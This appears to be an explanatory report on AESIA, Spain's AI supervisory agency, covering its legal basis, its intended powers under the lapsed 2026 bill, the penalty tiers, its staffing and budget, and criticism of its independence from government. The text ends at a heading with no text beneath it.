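# AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency: its role under the EU AI Act and the criticisms of it

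## What AESIA is and what powers it has

The Agencia Española de Supervisión de Inteligencia Artificial (AESIA) is Spain's state agency for supervising artificial intelligence. It belongs to the Ministry for Digital Transformation and is based in A Coruña. The government created it in August 2023, about a year before the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, came into force. The AI Act bans some uses of AI across the European Union and sets duties for others according to risk. It leaves most enforcement to national authorities, which each member state must name.

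Spain's government meant to name its authorities under the AI Act in the Congreso de los Diputados' *Proyecto de Ley Orgánica para el buen uso y la gobernanza* (2026), a bill that the lower house of parliament published on 12 June 2026. AESIA would have become the main authority, able to inspect AI systems, take them off the market and fine the companies responsible for them. The bill lapsed in October 2026, when the prime minister called an early election. As of December 2026, Spain therefore has no law spelling out AESIA's powers under the AI Act, and accounts differ on how much the agency can do in the meantime.

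### How market surveillance works

The AI Act takes its enforcement model from EU product safety law. For most goods, the manufacturer checks the product against the rules, sometimes with an outside testing body, and puts it on the market without needing an official's approval. A market surveillance authority then examines products on sale or in use and acts against those that break the rules.

The AI Act treats software for ranking job applicants, for example, as a high-risk system, which is legal but carries heavy duties. A company that sells it must keep technical documentation, run a quality management system and make human oversight possible. A market surveillance authority can demand the documentation, inspect the premises and have a laboratory test the software. These basic powers come from Article 14 of Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, the general EU regulation on market surveillance. The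 AI Act adds further procedures. Under Article 79, the authority evaluates a system it suspects of posing a risk and orders the company to correct it. Article 80 lets the authority challenge a company's judgement that its system is not high-risk. Article 82 covers systems that meet every requirement but still endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. If the company does not fix the problem, the authority can restrict the system or have it withdrawn. Fines follow a separate procedure, in which the company has a right to be heard.

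The explanatory memorandum and articles in the Congreso de los Diputados text describe member states' duties under Articles 70 and 74 of the AI Act. Under Article 70, each state must designate at least one market surveillance authority and at least one notifying authority, which approves and oversees the outside testers. It must also choose a single point of contact for the Commission and the public, and report every two years on whether its authorities have enough money and staff. Article 74, which covers the surveillance itself, requires yearly reports to the Commission on any use of banned practices and leaves many regulated products with the authorities that already oversee them. For AI in law enforcement, border control, justice and democratic processes, it requires authorities with a special degree of independence.

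### AESIA's legal origin

AESIA originated in the budget law for 2022, which authorised the government to promote a law creating an AI supervision agency with its own legal personality, assets and administrative powers. The startup law of 21 December 2022 provided the legal basis that Spanish public-sector rules require for a state agency. On 22 August 2023 the cabinet approved the agency's statute in *Real Decreto 729/2023* (2023), published in the BOE, Spain's official gazette. A royal decree is a government regulation and ranks below a law, which matters for the dispute over fines.

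The AI Act was still a proposal at the time. In the decree's preamble, the government said it had used the urgent procedure to prepare for the obligations the regulation would bring. The draft it was working from called for a single "national supervisory authority" in each country. Until the European rules arrived, the preamble said, AESIA would carry out voluntary supervision through quality seals and provide practical guides and supervised test environments for developers. The BOE's consolidated version of the statute records no amendments, so AESIA still operates under a text written before the regulation it is supposed to enforce.

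### The 2026 bill and its lapse

The bill was supposed to close that gap. On 8 June 2026 the bureau of the Congreso de los Diputados sent it to the committee on economy, trade and digital transformation, with a 30 June deadline for amendments. El Derecho's *El CERMI reclama que la futura ley de IA garantice los derechos* (2026), from late July, reported that CERMI, the umbrella body for people with disabilities, had sent its proposed amendments to the parliamentary groups. Among other things, CERMI wanted disability organisations to have a place in AESIA's governance.

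The bill got no further. On 5 October Prime Minister Pedro Sánchez announced a general election for 29 November. Caballero (2026), in *Presupuestos, asilo o Estatuto Marco sanitario*, written for the public broadcaster RTVE, listed AI regulation among the laws that would fall with the early election. González Senosiain (2026), in *La IA ya no está en el horizonte*, likewise concluded that the AI bill lapsed when parliament was dissolved on 6 October. The day before the vote, Europa Press' *Herencia para el nuevo Congreso* (2026) reported that only proposals from the regions and from citizens' initiatives had survived for the next Congress. Because the AI bill was a government bill, a new government that wants this law has to introduce it again.

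Spain's constitution requires an absolute majority in Congress for an organic law, but only three provisions of the 2026 bill had that status: two on remote biometric identification and one on elections. The rest, including AESIA's functions and nearly all the penalties, could return as an ordinary law, which would not need an absolute majority.

### What the bill would have assigned to AESIA

The bill has lapsed but remains the most detailed official plan for AESIA's powers. Its Article 5.2 first assigned the agency supervision of four of the eight practices banned by Article 5 of the AI Act: manipulative or deceptive techniques that cause significant harm (point a), the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities (point b), social scoring (point c), and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools (point f). It assigned the other four, which concern policing and biometrics, to the data protection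 authorities and the governing council of the judiciary.

The larger part of the list in the Congreso de los Diputados text consists of high-risk systems:

- critical infrastructure
- education and vocational training
- employment and the management of workers
- essential services and benefits, such as decisions on public assistance, but without credit scoring or the pricing of life and health insurance
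- emotion recognition, except in migration, asylum, border control, law enforcement and justice
- radio equipment, a category of regulated product that takes in most wireless devices.

AESIA would also have enforced the transparency duties of Article 50. A chatbot must make clear to people that they are dealing with a machine, providers must mark synthetic images, audio and text so that others can detect them, and anyone who publishes a deepfake must disclose that it is one. Under a closing provision, AESIA would also have enforced any other obligation on AI systems that the article had not assigned elsewhere. If the EU later banned another practice, AESIA would have enforced the ban until the cabinet chose another authority. If another regulator, such as one for machinery or toys, reported that it lacked the means to supervise AI, AESIA would have taken over the work until that regulator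 was ready.

A separate amendment to the electoral law gave AESIA responsibility for AI systems meant to influence how people vote. This change was to take effect only once AESIA had a new legal form, which the government promised to propose within six months.

AESIA would also have been Spain's single point of contact, dealing with the Commission and the other member states on behalf of all the Spanish authorities and gathering their reports on resources, banned practices and fines. It would have run the regulatory sandbox that the AI Act requires each country to set up, where companies test AI systems against the legal requirements under supervision.

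### Complaints

Article 85 of the AI Act lets any person or organisation complain to a market surveillance authority about a suspected breach. The bill gave that role to at least seven Spanish bodies, and people would have struggled to know which to approach, so the Congreso de los Diputados text made AESIA the single point of contact for complaints. AESIA would have forwarded each complaint to the competent authority within 10 working days. That authority could then ask for more information, inspect, order corrections, open penalty proceedings or close the case with reasons.

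Under Article 9, filing a complaint did not give the complainant the status of interested party in any penalty case, which in Spanish administrative law carries the right to see the file, submit arguments and appeal. Someone who believed that an algorithm had unfairly rejected their job application could therefore have prompted an investigation without any right to follow it. The government defended this in the explanatory memorandum by treating complaints as a way to detect breaches. It added that people would keep their existing rights under consumer, data protection and employment law, so a rejected applicant would have had to seek a remedy under those laws. According to El Derecho, CERMI wanted more from the bill itself, including accessible complaint channels and effective procedures for redress.

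### Penalties

The bill sorted infringements into classes and set a maximum fine for each, as a fixed sum and as a share of the company's worldwide turnover in the previous year.

| Class | Examples | Fixed ceiling | Share of turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very serious: banned practices | Social scoring, harmful manipulation | €35 million | 7% |
| Very serious: other | Failure to report a serious incident involving a high-risk system | €15 million | 3% |
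| Serious | No conformity assessment, inadequate human oversight, an undisclosed deepfake | €7.5 million | 1% |
| Minor | Missing contact details, incomplete information to an authority | €500,000 | 0.5% |

For a large company, the maximum fine is the fixed sum or the percentage of turnover, whichever is higher. In the top class, the percentage is higher once turnover passes €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €2 billion would face a maximum of €140 million. For small and medium-sized firms, including startups, the authority could apply the lower figure instead.

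These penalties are milder than those the AI Act allows. Article 99 permits fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover for breaches of the main duties on high-risk systems. The government reserved that tier only for failure to report a serious incident and capped most other breaches at €7.5 million or 1%. An employer that used recruitment software without competent human oversight, for example, would have risked at most half the fixed sum that EU law permits, or a third of the percentage.

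Article 40 of the Congreso de los Diputados text further reduced fines for companies that cooperated. Admitting responsibility took 25% off the proposed fine, and paying before the decision took off another 25%, so a company that did both would have paid €500,000 on a proposed fine of €1 million. In exchange, the company gave up any administrative appeal, and if it later went to court, it had to pay back the discount. A company that admitted a minor infringement and corrected everything in time would have received only a formal warning, which AESIA would not have published.

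Public bodies would have paid no fines. Article 99.8 of the AI Act lets each state decide whether to fine its own administration, and the government chose not to in Article 39. A ministry or town hall that broke the rules would have received a decision declaring the infringement, a warning and, where necessary, orders to stop or repair the damage. Individual officials could still have faced disciplinary proceedings. The exemption would have covered much of what AESIA supervises, since public bodies run many of the systems in education and public benefits. A private supplier of such a system could still have been fined.

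Besides imposing fines, the authority could have ordered a system withdrawn or disconnected if it posed an unacceptable or serious risk and the case involved a banned practice or a serious incident. In urgent cases it could have taken provisional measures for up to three months before opening proceedings. It would have had to decide cases of serious and very serious infringements within 18 months.

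### Whether AESIA can already fine

None of this had happened yet when the bill lapsed, but some accounts treat AESIA's power to fine as settled. El Plural's *España tiene un inspector de la IA con poder para multar* (September 2026) says the agency has had "full power" since August 2025 to impose penalties of up to €35 million.

The date and the figure both come from the AI Act. Its chapter on penalties began to apply on 2 August 2025, and Article 99 contains the €35 million ceiling. Under Article 99, each member state must also lay down its own rules on penalties, and Spain has not done so. In the explanatory memorandum in the Congreso de los Diputados text, the government wrote that the bill was necessary partly because only a rule with the rank of law can define infringements, grade penalties and assign the power to punish.

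AESIA's existing legal basis does not fill the gap. Its statute is a royal decree, which on the government's own reasoning has the wrong rank. The startup law has the right rank, but parliament passed it a year and a half before the AI Act was adopted, so it could not have classified breaches of that Act. The government's account is credible because AESIA belongs to one of its ministries, and ministers had every reason to present the agency as having full powers if they could. Press reports also differed. In November, Público's *La IA irrumpe en la campaña del 29N sin una ley estatal* reported that Spain still lacked a law granting the power to impose penalties, though the article was about the abuse of AI in elections.

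The claim is probably wrong, because AESIA appears to have no secure legal basis for fining anyone under the AI Act in December 2026. A company that received such a fine would have strong grounds for appeal. If a court upheld the fine, that would show that AESIA did have a secure legal basis.

It is less clear whether AESIA needs a law to use its other powers. The government argued that the whole structure of supervision needed a law to work effectively, but penalties were the one area where it said only a law would do. Inspections and orders to correct a system might therefore have a firmer legal basis than fines, at least where a company cooperates. The bans are part of an EU regulation, which applies directly, so companies in Spain have to obey them whether or not an agency can punish violations.

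### What lies outside AESIA's reach

Even with the bill in force, AESIA would not have supervised the AI models that attract most public attention. The European Commission, through its AI Office, supervises general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. The bill's explanatory memorandum excluded infringements in this area, but its articles were less consistent. Article 3 applied the law to providers of general-purpose models, while Article 5 gave AESIA powers over AI systems only. A new bill should remove this contradiction.

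The distinction between models and systems affects which authority can act. If a Spanish company builds a recruitment tool on somebody else's language model, the tool is a system and a national authority can examine it. If one company makes both the model and the product, Article 75 of the AI Act gives the AI Office powers over the product as well. AESIA would have played a modest part in supervising the models themselves. Under the Congreso de los Diputados text, AESIA, as single point of contact, would have coordinated Spanish opinions for the European AI Board, on which the member states sit.

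Several other fields were also outside AESIA's remit. Other Spanish regulators were responsible for banking, insurance, courts, policing, borders and most biometrics. Cars and aircraft stayed under their own rules. The Labour Inspectorate kept its powers over working conditions, so a firm that used algorithms to manage its staff could have had to answer to two authorities.

### Which duties apply in December 2026

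The AI Act takes effect in stages. Its bans have applied since 2 February 2025 and its rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. Most of the remaining rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, including the duties for high-risk systems in fields such as employment and education.

The EU changed that timetable through the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to its digital laws. The Omnibus postponed only part of the AI Act, although Acerete Hernández (2026), in *El Ómnibus no frena la regulación IA*, recalled that a headline saying Brussels was postponing the law spread in July, to widespread relief. On the eve of the August date, de la Serna (2026) reported in *El reglamento europeo de IA llega a su aplicación general* that new transparency duties were going ahead, while protections against AI tools in employment and migration had to wait. The Commission's November 2025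 proposal set outer limits of 2 December 2027 for the high-risk fields in Annex III of the AI Act and 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products of Annex I, but companies are bound by the adopted text.

The delay makes the loss of the bill matter less for AESIA. High-risk systems in infrastructure, education, employment and public benefits make up the longest part of its intended list, and companies do not yet have to meet the duties for them. But the bans on four practices and the transparency rules already apply.

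## The case for AESIA: an early start, its guidance, and whether staff and budget suffice

Spain's government created AESIA, its AI supervisor, before it knew exactly what the agency would have to do. Both the statute and the agency's initial plan, *Memoria y Plan Inicial de Actuación* (2024, revised that August), give readiness for the European rules as the reason.

The argument for starting early is mostly that it helps companies. A developer who learns the rules while designing a product can choose the training data, write the documentation and build in controls as part of normal work. Changing a product that customers already use costs more, and once penalties apply, a mistake can also lead to a fine. A supervisor that starts work before then can explain the rules while mistakes cost less to fix. Alberto Gago, AESIA's current director, made this case to a business club in October 2026.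 Código Cero's *A AESIA alíase coas empresas para converter a IA nun motor* (2026) quoted him as saying that regulation should become "a competitive advantage and not a barrier to innovation".

The government also had economic motives. The plan linked the agency to Spain's post-pandemic recovery programme and to a national strategy to make the country a leader in AI. La Moncloa's *AESIA*, a government presentation from June 2024, gave the agency a key role in gaining the benefits of AI while limiting its risks. The government therefore wanted AESIA to promote AI as well as police it, and the agency's public statements reflect both aims.

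AESIA's head start was shorter than the dates suggest. The cabinet approved its statute in August 2023, but its first employees arrived only in the summer of 2024, according to the agency's review of its first year (AESIA, 2025). The AI Act came into force at about the same time, on 1 August 2024. AESIA then had around six months before the bans applied and a year before the chapter on penalties did. The delay to the high-risk duties has since given companies more time to prepare.

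### What the two directors have said

Ignasi Belda ran AESIA until Gago's appointment took effect on 7 January 2026 (BOE, 2026). *Ignasi Belda, director of AESIA* (2026), an interview published two weeks later in the insurer's magazine MAPFRE Global Risks, still gave him the title. Belda listed the agency's main work as training and awareness, supervision, the sandbox and an "ideas laboratory" meant to anticipate the effects of AI on society. He said that most AI systems pose limited or no risk, and that many could help with problems such as climate change and disinformation.

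Belda also said that AESIA monitors the market, makes random checks to gauge compliance, and follows up reports from the public, other public bodies and the European alert system. AESIA had already written in August 2025 that it was monitoring possible banned systems on the Spanish market. Both accounts suggest that AESIA regards surveillance as part of its present work, but neither includes the number of checks, the kinds of system examined or the findings, so it is unclear how much surveillance the agency does.

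Gago spoke about AI risk more directly in September 2026, when he denied in La Región's *El director de la Aesia rechaza que la IA esté hoy “desbocada”* (2026) that AI is *desbocada*, a word for a bolting horse. He said that with Europe's rules and the institutions that oversee them, the technology is not out of control, though it needs more transparency and responsibility. Asked about warnings from AI developers, he answered that a human always decides whether to deploy a system. He wanted human supervision before deployment, and he wanted developers to accept the consequences if their systems harm people's health or rights.

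This reply covers only part of the problem. A person may decide to put a system into service and then have little control over what it does, particularly if it acts many times a day without anyone approving each step. Article 14 of the AI Act goes further than Gago's remark by requiring that people can effectively oversee a high-risk system while it is in use, as well as before. Gago's optimism also has little bearing on AESIA's duties, because the developers' warnings mostly concern the most advanced general-purpose models, which the Commission supervises.

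### The sandbox pilot

The early start produced 16 guides that companies can use today, which came out of a regulatory sandbox. Real Decreto 817/2023, from November 2023, set the sandbox's rules. Companies volunteered AI systems and, with help from officials, assessed their own systems against the main requirements of the draft AI Act: risk management, data governance, technical documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The government wanted to turn their experience into guidance for firms that had not taken part, especially small ones.

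Belda called the sandbox a close collaboration with the ministry's Directorate-General for AI, so AESIA shares the credit for it.

Gago calls the pilot the first of its kind in Europe. According to Código Cero, he said it ended successfully and without any incident, and that it had shown innovation to be compatible with fundamental rights. The claim about fundamental rights goes further than the evidence, because companies that volunteer for a supervised test are probably more careful than average, and officials were on hand to help them. An incident-free pilot shows that careful firms can work through the requirements with support. It is much weaker evidence about a firm that buys cheap recruitment software and doesn't read the manual.

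### The 16 guides

The guides cover the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, including risk management, data governance, human oversight, cybersecurity and incident reporting. They are useful because the regulation is general. In *AESIA's AI Guidelines*, the lawyer Joanna Rozanska writes that companies' uncertainty comes from the gap between the legal text and its practical application. She counts the guides among the first structured sets of interpretative criteria from a public authority in Europe.

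Human oversight shows the difficulty. Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants. Under Article 14 of the AI Act, it must design the product so that the recruiter can understand its limits, interpret the ranking, disregard it, stop the system, and stay aware of the tendency to trust it too much. The regulation does not specify how the interface should do this. The company has to decide whether to show reasons for each ranking, whether to let a recruiter bring back an applicant near the bottom of the list, and whether to record each override. If recruiters accept 99 rankings out of 100, it also has to ask whether they are exercising any oversight. A company that answers these questions during design can document the answers and show them to an inspector later.

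Good guidance shortens that work, but following it does not guarantee compliance. Rozanska notes that the AESIA guides are formally non-binding and addressed to the Spanish market. A company cannot cite them as law, and a court could interpret the AI Act differently.

Technical standards carry more weight than AESIA's guides. Under Article 40 of the AI Act, once the EU has published the reference of a harmonised standard, authorities must presume that a system built to it meets the requirements the standard covers. A firm that follows an AESIA guide gets no such presumption. The European Commission's guidelines on applying the regulation do not bind the courts either, but they are meant for the whole EU, so a company selling in several countries has more reason to rely on them. Where a Spanish guide differs from a later standard or Commission guideline, following the European text is safer.

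The guides may still have more influence than their legal status gives them. AESIA would find it awkward to punish a company for following the agency's own advice, and the company could cite the guides as evidence of good faith. That protection would be weaker before another Spanish regulator, which did not write the guides. Rozanska also expects them to influence how authorities outside Spain approach compliance. That is plausible while few alternatives exist, but less so once European standards are complete.

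Sixteen documents are also a lot for a small firm with no lawyer, so AESIA offers direct help. Gago said in October 2026 that its enquiries mailbox had handled more than 1,200 requests and that the agency had carried out over 500 AI literacy activities. These figures measure demand and effort, but not whether companies changed their products as a result, which is what the early start was supposed to achieve. Many of the indicators in the initial plan have the same weakness because they count workshops, attendees, meetings and publications.

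Guidance has continued to appear since the bill lapsed. In November 2026 the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital issued its own guide for public bodies, *Guía para la adopción ética de la inteligencia artificial*. It covers banned uses, high-risk systems, procurement and the penalty rules for public administrations. Its first principle is that AI assists public employees while people keep responsibility for the final decision.

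### Advice for Poland and Lithuania

Poland and Lithuania have taken an interest in the Spanish model. Their officials visited AESIA's headquarters in September 2026 and learned how Spain is applying the AI Act and how the agency supervises and supports companies, according to esRadio's *La Aesia recibe en La Coruña a delegaciones de Polonia y Lituania* (2026). The visits were part of a project under the Commission's Technical Support Instrument, which helps member states with reforms. The Commission chose the project from more than 300 applications.

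Two governments thought AESIA worth visiting and the Commission supported the project, which is some evidence of the agency's standing. But the project's full title is *Improving the implementation of the AI Act in Poland, Lithuania and Spain*, so Spain is taking part to improve its own implementation as well as to advise. Choosing the project also did not involve judging AESIA's inspections.

AESIA also said in its August 2025 review that Spain took part in around twenty working groups of the EU's AI Office, with the maximum number of participants allowed. This gives Spain a say in how the rules develop, but it also takes up the time of AESIA's small staff.

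### Planned posts and people hired

AESIA's founders planned for 23 staff in the first year and 41 from 2024 onwards, unless the agency gained further powers. Its staff has grown more slowly than planned, but by the agency's own count it has now passed the target.

| Date | Posts in the plan | People in post |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 23 | None |
| 2024 | 41 | First employees from the summer |
| August 2025 | 41 | About 30 |
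| October 2026 | 41 | 50 |

The last two figures in the right-hand column come from AESIA and its director. Gago said the agency had gone from a project under construction to a team of fifty in just over a year and a half. Counting from the arrival of the first staff, reaching fifty took more than two years.

Most of the 41 posts in the plan were for management and support work that any new public body needs, not for examining AI systems. Thirty were for civil servants and 10 for contract staff, with the director making up the total. Only 15 posts, two of them secretarial, were in the two departments that would deal with AI systems, testing and certification. The other 26 were in the director's office, the general secretariat and the divisions for personnel, finance, legal affairs and general administration.

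In the revised text, officials added a department for investigation and supervision, which would start with a head, one specialist and a secretary. The costed table of 41 posts had no separate row for this department. Because the staffing total doesn't quite match the revised list of tasks, 41 is a poor measure of what supervision requires.

In July 2024 AESIA advertised posts to be filled by free appointment, which lets it choose among qualified civil servants at its discretion (BOE, *Resolución de 2 de julio de 2024*, 2024). The following year it used a competition to fill five vacancies with civil servants from other offices: four systems analysts and a section head for finance (BOE, *Resolución de 14 de mayo de 2025*, 2025). The competition took less than three months from the call to the result.

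Hiring from outside the civil service was much slower. In March 2025 AESIA advertised 19 permanent contract posts. It published the results 15 months later, in its *Resolución de la Dirección* (2026) of 1 July, which named 15 people and left four posts unfilled. Eight of the 15 won general graduate posts. The other seven were three specialists in information technology applied to AI, one in mathematics applied to AI, one in AI innovation systems, and two people in communications and institutional relations. Under the decision's timetable, the winners had about two months to submit documents and sign contracts. Most of the growth from about 30 people to 50 may therefore date from the late summer of 2026.

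AESIA opened another competition for existing civil servants on 23 March 2026. By 23 July, it had settled only which candidates could take part (*Resolución de la Dirección*, 2026). The agency was still recruiting for part of its structure almost three years after the cabinet approved its statute.

### The budget

For 2023 the government planned to spend €1.45 million on AESIA, with about €600,000 for staff and €850,000 for other costs. The state budget had set aside €5 million for AI supervision that year, so a lack of money did not hold the agency back. AESIA had no employees until 2024 and therefore cannot have spent the staff money as planned.

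The 2024 plan came to €5 million, split almost equally between staff (€2.51 million) and other costs (€2.49 million). The largest non-staff item was €1.17 million for studies and technical work, so the agency expected from the beginning to buy much of its expertise. That amount was nearly twice the €615,000, including social security, that the plan allowed for all ten contract employees.

Its planned salaries help to explain why. The three contract technicians in the two AI departments would each have earned €21,415 a year before tax, and few people who can test a machine-learning system would accept that. The contract advisers would have earned €67,291. The 19 posts advertised in 2025 were outside the public sector's collective agreement, which may have allowed AESIA to offer more.

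These are planning figures for a smaller agency, so they cannot show what a staff of fifty costs in 2026. In the latest spending decision, on 25 August 2026, the cabinet changed the legal limits on what AESIA may commit from later years' budgets, according to the Ministerio de Hacienda's *Autorizada la modificación de los límites de gasto* (2026). The change lets the agency sign agreements with other bodies, commission work and contract services that it needs for its functions. The higher limit gives AESIA more room to bring in help over several years, but does not itself increase its annual budget.

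### Whether the resources are enough

Article 70.3 of the AI Act requires member states to give their authorities adequate technical, financial and human resources. Each authority needs enough permanently available staff with a thorough understanding of AI, data, data protection, cybersecurity, fundamental rights, health and safety risks, and the relevant standards and laws. States must review these needs every year. The article sets no minimum number of staff, so whether fifty people are enough depends on what they have to do.

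Article 70.3's requirement for permanent staff is difficult for an agency that buys in expertise. A contractor can test a recruitment system for bias, but someone at AESIA has to choose the test, understand the result and defend it if the company goes to court. The 15 appointments of July 2026 are therefore better evidence of compliance than the August decision on contracts. Five were explicitly for technical or innovation work on AI, and some of the eight general graduates may have similar skills.

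AESIA probably has enough people for its present workload. Its enquiry mailbox was already open in August 2025, so the 1,200 enquiries received by October 2026 average fewer than 20 a week. The duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply, and the agency appears to have no secure power to fine. Its work is now mostly giving guidance, cooperating with other authorities and watching for banned practices, which fifty people should be able to manage.

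The lapsed bill would have given AESIA a far larger role, and the initial plan adds an AI safety institute, technical support for judges and a certification centre whose members would come from AESIA's own staff. If a full examination of one high-risk system took three specialists two months, the people in the 13 non-secretarial posts the plan gave the two AI departments could complete about 24 a year, working on nothing else. Today's team is larger, but Gago's total does not separate staff who can examine a system from those who run the office.

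The government can fairly reply that the plan allowed for more posts if AESIA's powers grew, and that the delay to the high-risk duties leaves time to fill them. Recruiting staff may be harder than finding the money. AESIA took 15 months to fill 15 of 19 permanent posts, so a new government that wants the agency ready for the high-risk duties would have to start recruiting well before those duties take effect.

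## Whether AESIA is independent of government, and its seat in A Coruña

AESIA's critics object mainly to who controls the agency, so more staff would not satisfy them. The Ministry for Digital Transformation, which promotes AI in Spain, also chairs AESIA, appoints its board and sets its guidelines. The government promised in the 2026 bill to reform the agency and make it independent, but that promise lapsed with the bill.

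### Who runs the agency

Under Article 12 of the 2023 statute, the Secretary of State for Digitalisation and AI is also AESIA's president. Spain's cabinet appoints secretaries of state without a parliamentary vote and can dismiss them, so AESIA gets a new president whenever the government replaces that official.

The president chairs the governing council, which has nine voting members. Under the statute in the BOE, the other eight are the director, four representatives of AESIA's own ministry, one each from the finance and industry ministries, and one AI expert. The minister appoints the expert on the proposal of two advisory bodies. The council still had this make-up when it first met in A Coruña in February 2025, according to the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital's *The AESIA begins its on-site activity in the city of A Coruña* (2025).

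Decisions need a simple majority, and the president breaks ties. The Secretary of State and the ministry's four representatives make five of the nine, so one ministry can win any vote even if everyone else objects. (This assumes that the digital ministry kept all four seats when the government split the old economy ministry in late 2023.)

The council appoints and removes the director, but only on the president's proposal. The director reports to the president and must follow guidelines set by the ministry. The articles on the post set no term of office or grounds for dismissal, so a director who opened an awkward case could lose the job at the next council meeting.

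AESIA also has an internal control committee. The council chooses three of its own members to serve on it, again on the president's proposal. They cannot have management duties in the agency, which rules out the director, so at least two of the three must come from ministries. The committee checks the budget, the accounts and progress towards the agency's objectives, and must verify that AESIA acts impartially and independently. It reports at least every six months to the council, which the ministry controls.

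### Why critics see a conflict of interest

The Secretary of State has several conflicting jobs. The office runs Spain's AI strategy, which aims to spread the technology through companies and public services, and contains the Directorate-General for AI, which drafts the rules. Under the Congreso de los Diputados text, that directorate would have approved and overseen the outside testers for many high-risk systems. The Secretary of State also presides over AESIA, which is supposed to act when an AI product breaks the law.

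The overlap extends to individual officials. Carlos Ruiz de Toledo Rodríguez wrote *Agencia Española de Supervisión de la Inteligencia Artificial*, an article defending the agency, with Artero Muñoz and Mairal Medina. Its author note describes him as head of the AESIA project, a member of the agency's council and deputy director-general for grants at the Secretariat of State. An official responsible for public grants has an interest in seeing the funded projects succeed, and as a council member he also helps oversee the agency that may have to restrict them. Holding both posts is not evidence of misconduct.

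The conflict is sharpest when AESIA investigates the government itself. Suppose a ministry uses software to decide which benefit claims need a closer look, and AESIA finds that nobody properly checks the results. The 2026 bill exempted public bodies from fines, so the main penalty would have been an official finding that the ministry broke the law. Most members of AESIA's council are officials of the same government, so they would have had strong reason to want that finding softened or delayed.

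The government can point to some protections. Article 8 of the statute guarantees AESIA "technical independence" and full autonomy in using its powers. A company can challenge the director's decisions in court but cannot ask the minister to overturn them. The director may not hold another job. The decree's wording indicates that the government followed the opinion of the Council of State, its highest advisory body. Ministerial control also brings some accountability, because ministers answer to parliament.

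These protections help more against pressure from companies than against pressure from the ministry, because the people who might threaten the agency's autonomy can also remove its director. AESIA has published so little about its checks that it is difficult to tell whether any minister has interfered in a case. Critics therefore rely on a strong argument about the agency's structure.

### The change of director

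AESIA has had two directors. The council appointed the first, Ignasi Belda, on 12 June 2024, according to the BOE's *Resolución de 12 de junio de 2024* (2024). The selection was fairly open. According to the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital's *El Consejo Rector de la AESIA nombra a Ignasi Belda como director* (2024), 106 people applied and a committee of experts advised the president on the choice. The statute doesn't require an open call or a committee, so a later president could choose a director without either.

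At its meeting on 18 December 2025, the council accepted Belda's departure and appointed Alberto Gago by a unanimous vote of the members present (BOE, 2026). Belda left on 6 January 2026 "at his own request", according to the official notice in the BOE, which gives no further reason. Gago took over the next day.

In *Alberto Gago, new director of the Spanish Agency for Artificial Intelligence Supervision* (2025), the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital described the government's aims in general terms, saying the appointment would open "a new stage" and strengthen AESIA as a source of public confidence in AI. The ministry had praised Belda's academic and professional career in AI, whereas AESIA (2025) said Gago had trained in translation, European law, data protection and international relations.

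Belda resigned after less than 19 months, and these notices contain no sign that the ministry forced him out. The lack of a fixed term matters more because of the general election of 29 November 2026. The next government can appoint a new president of AESIA on its first day and have the council replace Gago soon afterwards.

### AlgorithmWatch's criticism, and what has changed

Some of these worries predate the agency. In February 2023, AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates automated decision-making, examined the plans in *What to expect from Europe's first AI oversight agency*. It found them "very industry-friendly", with little space for civil society. It also reported that Spain had promised an entity independent of the government. Six months later, the cabinet approved a statute that attached AESIA to a ministry.

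Part of the complaint about industry was that outside organisations were helping to design the agency. The consultancy Deloitte and OdiseIA, an AI association, had drafted the first guides for companies. The government was also paying a contractor to define AESIA's internal processes and the kinds of staff it needed. David Cabo, co-director of the transparency group Civio, told AlgorithmWatch that this work should be in public hands, because knowledge bought from outside would not stay in the agency.

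Civil society organisations asked to help design the agency but were not included. More than fifty of them wrote to the government in September 2022, and Carme Artigas, then Secretary of State, met some of their representatives a few weeks later. Several people at the meeting said that she dismissed the idea of including the organisations. Four months later, they had heard nothing more. The digital rights activist Judith Membrives also objected that the planned staff included no one from the humanities or social sciences, and asked how the agency would observe AI's effects on society without them.

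AESIA now has its own staff, which partly answers Cabo's criticism, although it still planned to contract out much of its technical work. Companies also now face binding rules, whereas in 2023 the plan relied heavily on a voluntary quality seal. The seal remains in the statute, which also lets the director approve annual prizes for organisations that earn it.

Civil society has gained less, with no reserved seat on the council. The one outside expert represents the AI "ecosystem", which could include companies and researchers as well as campaigners. In July 2026 CERMI, the disability organisation, was still asking for a place in AESIA's governance. AESIA has an ideas laboratory, a discussion group that includes researchers from the local university, but its members do not vote on the agency's plans or its director. As for Membrives' question, none of the specialist contract posts filled in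 July 2026 was for work on social effects or fundamental rights.

The complaints channel in the 2026 bill would have let campaigners prompt an investigation. The bill would also have protected people from retaliation if they reported breaches from inside a company. Neither measure would have given civil society a say in the agency's priorities.

### How much independence the AI Act requires

The AI Act has two standards of independence, and AESIA's position is much weaker under the stricter one.

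Article 70.1 of the AI Act requires every national authority to use its powers "independently, impartially and without bias". Article 11 of Regulation 2019/1020 uses almost the same words for product safety inspectors, many of whom work inside ministries. A body attached to a government can therefore probably meet this standard if it decides its cases impartially. To show that AESIA breaches Article 70.1, a critic would need more than its organisation chart, for example evidence that the ministry had steered a case.

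Article 74.8 covers AI systems used in policing, migration and borders, justice and democratic processes, including biometric systems used for those purposes. To supervise them, a state must choose its data protection authority or another body that meets the conditions in Articles 41 to 44 of Directive 2016/680, the EU's data protection law for the police. Those articles require "complete independence". In *Commission v Germany* (2010), a case about data protection authorities, the EU Court of Justice held that the mere risk of political influence over their decisions was enough to undermine that independence, so under this standard critics do not have to show that anyone interfered.

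| Guarantee | Standard under Article 74.8 | AESIA's 2023 statute | Reform promised in the 2026 bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | None from anyone | Ministry sets guidelines | None on surveillance, inspections or penalties |
| Term of office | At least four years | No fixed term | Fixed term, length left open |
| Dismissal | Only for serious misconduct or no longer meeting the conditions of the post | On the president's proposal, with no grounds required | Only on listed grounds |
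| Appointment | Transparent procedure | President proposes, council votes | Transparent procedure |

AESIA fails this test, so the government's bill assigned AI in border control to the AEPD, the data protection authority, and AI in the courts to the CGPJ, the governing council of Spain's judges. The government cited Article 74.8 as the reason in the explanatory memorandum. It wanted AESIA to supervise AI in elections, but only after a reform.

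### The promised reform

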